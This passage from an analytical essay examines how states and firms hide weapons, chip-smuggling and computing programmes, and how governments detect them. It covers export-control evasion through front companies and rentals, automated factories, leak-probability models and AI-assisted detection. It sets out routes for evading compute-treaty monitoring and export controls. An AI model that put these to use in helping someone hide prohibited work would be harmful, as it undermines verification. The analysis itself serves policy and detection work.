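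Smaller cases involve less elaborate fronts. Fortune (2025) describes a Florida exporter that presented itself as an estate agency but, according to the authorities, never handled a property deal. It allegedly sent 400 chips to China before investigators stopped two further shipments. Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case that the Justice Department said involved at least $160 million of chips. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that prosecutors arrested a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

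In October 2026 Malaysia stopped $12.2 million worth of AI servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow of hidden shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some mismatch is normal because customs offices classify goods and assign their origin differently, but this one is large. Chinese importers also had little reason to hide the servers from their own customs officers, since selling restricted chips is legal in China.

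Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence that its chips were being diverted. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, and that knowing the final users was "a real problem". He said Nvidia had developed software to help locate its chips, though not every customer or country would accept it.

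Hidden ownership can also make smuggling unnecessary. A Chinese company may generally rent computing power from a data centre abroad, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The legality of a rental can therefore depend on who ultimately controls the chips' owner. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing capacity. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Megaspeed had a network of ultimate owners with possible ties to China. In November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two American buyers with Chinese owners. Domestic companies like these no longer have to tell FinCEN who owns them.

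On 16 November the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. The requirement may slow the trade through those countries, but several hundred thousand chips had probably reached China before it began. Investigators discovered individual schemes within a year or two, in time to prosecute people but not to keep the chips out.

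Smugglers who supply a whole market have to keep shipping, so investigators get repeated chances to catch them. If each shipment had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing the buyer, the chance of exposure would be about 96 percent over thirty shipments but only 19 percent over two. A small hidden factory might need only a couple of shipments of machinery. If that machinery were not subject to trade controls, the chance per shipment would probably be much lower than 10 percent, because no licensing office or customs officer would be looking for the machinery.

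## What automated factories and AI change

A hidden factory still needs people to run and repair its machines after they arrive, and several of the programmes described so far were discovered because such people talked. Automation lets a factory run with fewer workers, and AI may also replace some of the engineers who understand what the factory is for. But governments can also use AI to search more images and records than any team of analysts could review.

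### Factories with few people inside

The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2018, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. A firm that bought 20 robots would account for about 1/30,000 of a year's installations, so the purchase alone would give nobody a reason to ask what the robots were for.

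A lights-out factory is automated enough to run with few or no workers on site. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* reports that by 2003 a plant owned by the Japanese company Fanuc could run unsupervised for up to a month, with robots building about 50 other robots a day. Wu and Hong (2026), in Xinhua's *Visiting a "Dark Factory"*, describe a machine-tool plant in Shenyang at ten at night, with carts delivering parts to about a dozen large machines and almost nobody in sight. Each worker there used to look after at most two machines. The same report describes an ore-processing plant where staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

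Most such plants still have people working in them. The electronics company Xiaomi told New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated" at its phone factory in Changping. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that 81 percent of the whole production line is automated and that people still supervise and maintain it. China has more than 56,000 smart factories at the official "basic" level but only 15 at the highest level, according to Wu and Hong.

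None of these accounts gives the number of technicians a plant needs or how often suppliers' engineers visit, but we can estimate a rough minimum number of visits from how long a plant can run alone. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* describes a process at the engine maker MTU that makes airfoils and can run alone for up to 66 hours. If a whole plant worked like that all year, someone would have to go in about 130 times. A plant that could run alone for a month would need about 12 visits a year. Frequent visits would not necessarily create many witnesses, because the same three people might make every visit. But a supplier's specialist would sometimes have to come, and would see at least part of the plant.

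Automation works best when a factory makes one thing for a long time. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (Yan, 2026) reports that an unmanned line at a TCL plant in Guangzhou produces an air conditioner every seven seconds. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) explains that a group of machines producing the same part for weeks can run unattended through a night shift, but a change of product, or one fixture drifting out of position, can cause the run to fail. Software that predicts breakdowns would help, but most companies have only reached pilot projects, and many of their systems only display a warning, so someone has to be there to read it. Siemens, which sells software for such plants, also says that unmanned production is easy for a standard product and harder when there are many variants.

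A team inventing a new way of making things would constantly change its parts and procedures, which automated lines handle badly. It would need people through the years of trial and error, and could do without most of them only after the design had settled. A team copying a known machine would reach that stage sooner. Factory automation therefore helps most with copying known machines, which was already the easiest kind of programme to hide.

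### How much a smaller staff reduces leaks

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, devised a simple way to estimate how staff numbers affect secrecy. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He assumed that each insider has the same small chance, *p*, of giving the secret away in any year, on purpose or by accident. For a constant group of *N* people over *T* years,

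chance of a leak ≈ 1 − exp(−*pNT*),

where *pNT* is the number of leaks to expect. His own formula is slightly more complicated, but gives almost the same answer when the expected number of leaks per year is small. It behaves oddly for huge groups, because it never gives more than a 63 percent chance of a leak in the first year, even with a million people in on the secret.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated), and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. With 30,000 people and six years for PRISM, *p* is 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, but the FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million.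 Grimes used the lowest figure because it is the most favourable to the conspirators.

The table gives the chance of a leak within ten years for both ends of his range.

| People who know the secret | *p* = 4 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33% | More than 99% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 12% |

For a programme of 500 people, the choice of *p* determines whether the secret is almost safe or will probably get out. The low figure for PRISM depends on counting the agency's entire staff as insiders. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, *p* would be about 120 in a million. Grimes's assumptions favour secrecy, which made sense when he was arguing that huge conspiracies fail, because they fail even on those assumptions. But his figure is a poor guide to whether a small conspiracy would succeed, and the 2 percent risk of exposure for 500 people is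 probably too low.

The figure could instead be too high, because all three secrets in the sample came out. Grimes recognised this, but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. All three cases also come from a country where an insider can go to a newspaper or a court. Biopreparat, the Soviet network that hid weapons work under the cover of making vaccines, fits the low rate better. Its first important defector came forward after about fifteen years. If it had 5,000 staff over that time, the FBI rate would predict about 18 leaks, whereas the low rate gives a 26 percent chance of at least one.

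Three cases are very few, and later work has not added to them. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes but did not change the results for groups of constant size. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses the same value of *p*.

The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. A foreign intelligence service can offer money or a new life abroad to employees who would not have leaked on their own, and it may find the plant without an insider's help. The figures in the table are therefore closer to the chance that a secret gets out when nobody is looking for it.

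Robots may reduce *N* by less than the number of jobs they replace, because only people who understand the secret count towards *N*, and robots mostly replace people who load and tend machines. At the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for A. Q. Khan, the workers thought the parts were for oil and gas. Replacing 200 people like them with robots would remove some who might have noticed something strange, but hardly anyone who could have explained it. AI that did the work of the designers and process engineers would reduce *N* more.

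The remaining staff might also be more likely to leak the secret, because each would know more of the plan and a foreign service could concentrate on recruiting them. If a programme cut its informed staff from 500 to 50 but each became five times as likely to leak, the expected number of leaks would fall by half instead of by nine tenths. At the FBI rate, the chance of a leak within ten years would fall from 71 percent to 46 percent.

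### A race between hiding and finding

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models could replace scarce experts by supplying much of the tacit knowledge whose absence slowed earlier nuclear programmes. They also argue that companies will keep improving the models for commercial reasons unrelated to weapons. Alexander Montgomery, who stressed tacit knowledge in explaining why A. Q. Khan's customers struggled, doubts that states will easily absorb new technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is unlike specialised machinery because people in most countries already use it.

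Their model gives one score to the ability to hide a nuclear programme and another to the ability to detect one. The balance is

advantage to the hider = concealment score − detection score,

and it begins at 20 − 50 = −30, which favours the detectors. The concealment score then rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score rises in steps, because Allison and Herzog think governments improve detection mainly after a crisis, as they did when the discoveries in Iraq led to the additional protocol. In the basic version, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven.

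The model includes three speeds of AI progress. With "limited" AI, the concealment score initially doubles about every three years and overtakes detection after 6.3 years. With "disruptive" AI, doubling takes 25 months, and the same equations give a crossover at about 4.4 years. With "transformative" AI, doubling takes seven months, and concealment overtakes detection after little more than a year.

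Allison and Herzog then assume that a state somewhere in the world makes a secret attempt about once every twenty years, and calculate the chance that at least one attempt goes undetected within a decade. In one variation, governments invest heavily in detection from the start, gaining 32 points in three steps by year six. In another, states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding becomes much easier.

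| AI progress | Basic version | Heavy investment in detection | More attempts | Heavy investment and more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog chose these inputs because they seemed plausible. Nobody has measured a country's concealment score, and they describe the model as a way to organise thinking, not a forecast. The inputs largely determine the outcome: concealment can rise to 120, while detection in the basic version never exceeds 59, so concealment eventually overtakes detection at any speed of AI progress.

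The most encouraging result, 0.3 percent, depends on ending the calculation after ten years. At that point, with limited AI and heavy investment, the concealment score is 80 and the detection score is 82. Under the same equations, the concealment score would pass the detection score about four months later.

The starting point is also hard to reconcile with history. Under the model's formula, a secret programme at a gap of −30 has less than one chance in 100,000 of escaping detection, yet Iraq hid its calutrons for nine years. Allison and Herzog support their rate of attempts partly by counting the clandestine programmes uncovered since 1991, but that count omits any programmes that remain undiscovered.

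Their point about timing depends less on the exact scores. They find that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. An upgrade made in response to a crisis by definition comes after at least one programme has escaped detection.

The model covers only nuclear weapons. Atomically precise manufacturing needs no uranium or plutonium and has no known signature, so its detection score would have to start well below 50.

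### Hidden computing

The data on AI chips is better, because a few companies make nearly all of them and researchers have tried to trace them. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 study, the source of the earlier comparison of large and small data centres, starts from figures by Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

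Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, and their rough guess for the number unaccounted for is around a million. That is at least twice the upper end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's range for chips that would escape monitoring under a treaty, although the two estimates count different things. Ordinary firms that have never had a reason to publish what they own may hold most of the million. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since a seller's records may name a buyer who no longer has the chips.

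It is also easier to find out who owns the chips than where they are. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of them, though it looked only for large sites.

Even someone who had secretly collected all million chips could hardly run them unnoticed in one building. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that an H100 draws roughly one kilowatt, so a million chips would draw about a gigawatt, which is about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

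Large clusters also need constant repairs. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some faults need a technician to unplug a connector and plug it back in, or to clean dust off a fibre. The builders could install spare equipment and leave broken parts alone, but they would need more chips and more time.

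A computing site can nevertheless run unattended if its work is less demanding. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel capsule filled with nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen and the absence of people who might bump equipment or pull out cables. But the capsule had none of the graphics chips used to train AI, and nobody could repair a server until the capsule came up. Teague and colleagues think a state hiding a large cluster would be more likely to choose an underground site or a disguised industrial building.

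AI research is much harder to detect than large-scale training. Scher's example of hard-to-detect research uses eight H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric shower. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 130 megawatts, more than 10,000 times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, a manageable list for an intelligence agency. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use that much electricity.

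A secret project could not stay that small throughout. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and that some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. Researchers trying to advance the frontier therefore have to test their ideas on many more chips, which makes them easier to detect. But better algorithms reduce the computing power a given capability requires. If a dangerous capability came to need 1,000 chips instead of 100,000, even the final stage would need only about a megawatt of power and cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's.

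The same pattern might hold for a new manufacturing technology. A laboratory with a few instruments would be almost impossible to detect, while a plant producing useful quantities would need more power, materials and staff. Governments would have to notice the expansion, which could take only days if Drexler's projections held.

### What AI gives the searchers

The clearest performance figures for AI-assisted detection also come from data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and the result does not show how well the program would detect data centres whose owners were trying to hide them.

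Results for nuclear sites are less clear. Allison and Herzog report that AI analysis of satellite heat measurements shows early promise, but that states deliberately obscure the signs it relies on. The IAEA is using AI to review surveillance images and support remote monitoring, which mainly helps at sites it already knows about.

Monitoring nuclear tests is an easier task for AI than finding hidden factories. The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining measurements of ground movement, sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. It aims to detect at least 90 percent of explosions as small as one kiloton. Earthquakes happen constantly, so the software has plenty of examples to learn from. Software for finding hidden factories would have at most a few dozen known secret weapons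 plants to learn from, built decades apart with different technologies, and no nanofactories.

Software could overcome this by learning what legitimate plants look like and flagging any plant whose inputs do not match its claimed product, the kind of mismatch that made Henry Gomberg suspicious at Dimona. Allison and Herzog say that intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records, but give no figures for how often it succeeds.

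An invented example suggests how much such a check might achieve. In the earlier search of 100,000 industrial buildings, a sensor flagged about 1,000 innocent ones and had a 90 percent chance of flagging the secret plant. Suppose software then examines the records of every flagged building, clears 95 percent of the innocent ones, and wrongly clears a secret plant one time in ten. About 50 innocent buildings remain on the list, and there is an 81 percent chance that the secret plant is also on it. Investigators could visit them all within a few months. In the earlier example, they needed an informant to narrow the search to 50 buildings.

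The example assumes that the two tests fail independently and that the records are available and true. A government can obtain electricity bills and customs declarations for buildings on its own territory, so AI could do a good deal to help it detect secret work by private groups, for instance by combining scattered records like those the Reedley laboratory probably left. Another state will not hand over such records for its own secret plant, and may falsify the ones it publishes. AI also makes convincing false records easier to produce.

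Scher proposes detecting research banned by a treaty by having AI review the code of declared laboratories and by testing their models for unexplained gains in ability. Such a gain might be the first sign of a secret project, but it would appear only after the research had succeeded.

Automation gives governments something new to look for. An automated plant records what its machines do, and people may supervise it over a network from another building. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the network might learn more than it could from any machinist, including how many parts the plant had made and their dimensions. The builders could cut the plant off from outside networks, but they would then need more people inside it.

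Agencies also have to adopt these tools in time. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software can go unused for years while officials argue about secrecy, sovereignty and how to validate it, whereas a secret programme can use a commercial model on the day it comes out. If a programme starting today takes four years and governments need two years to respond, they have to detect it within the first two years, so a tool that takes three years to approve would arrive too late.
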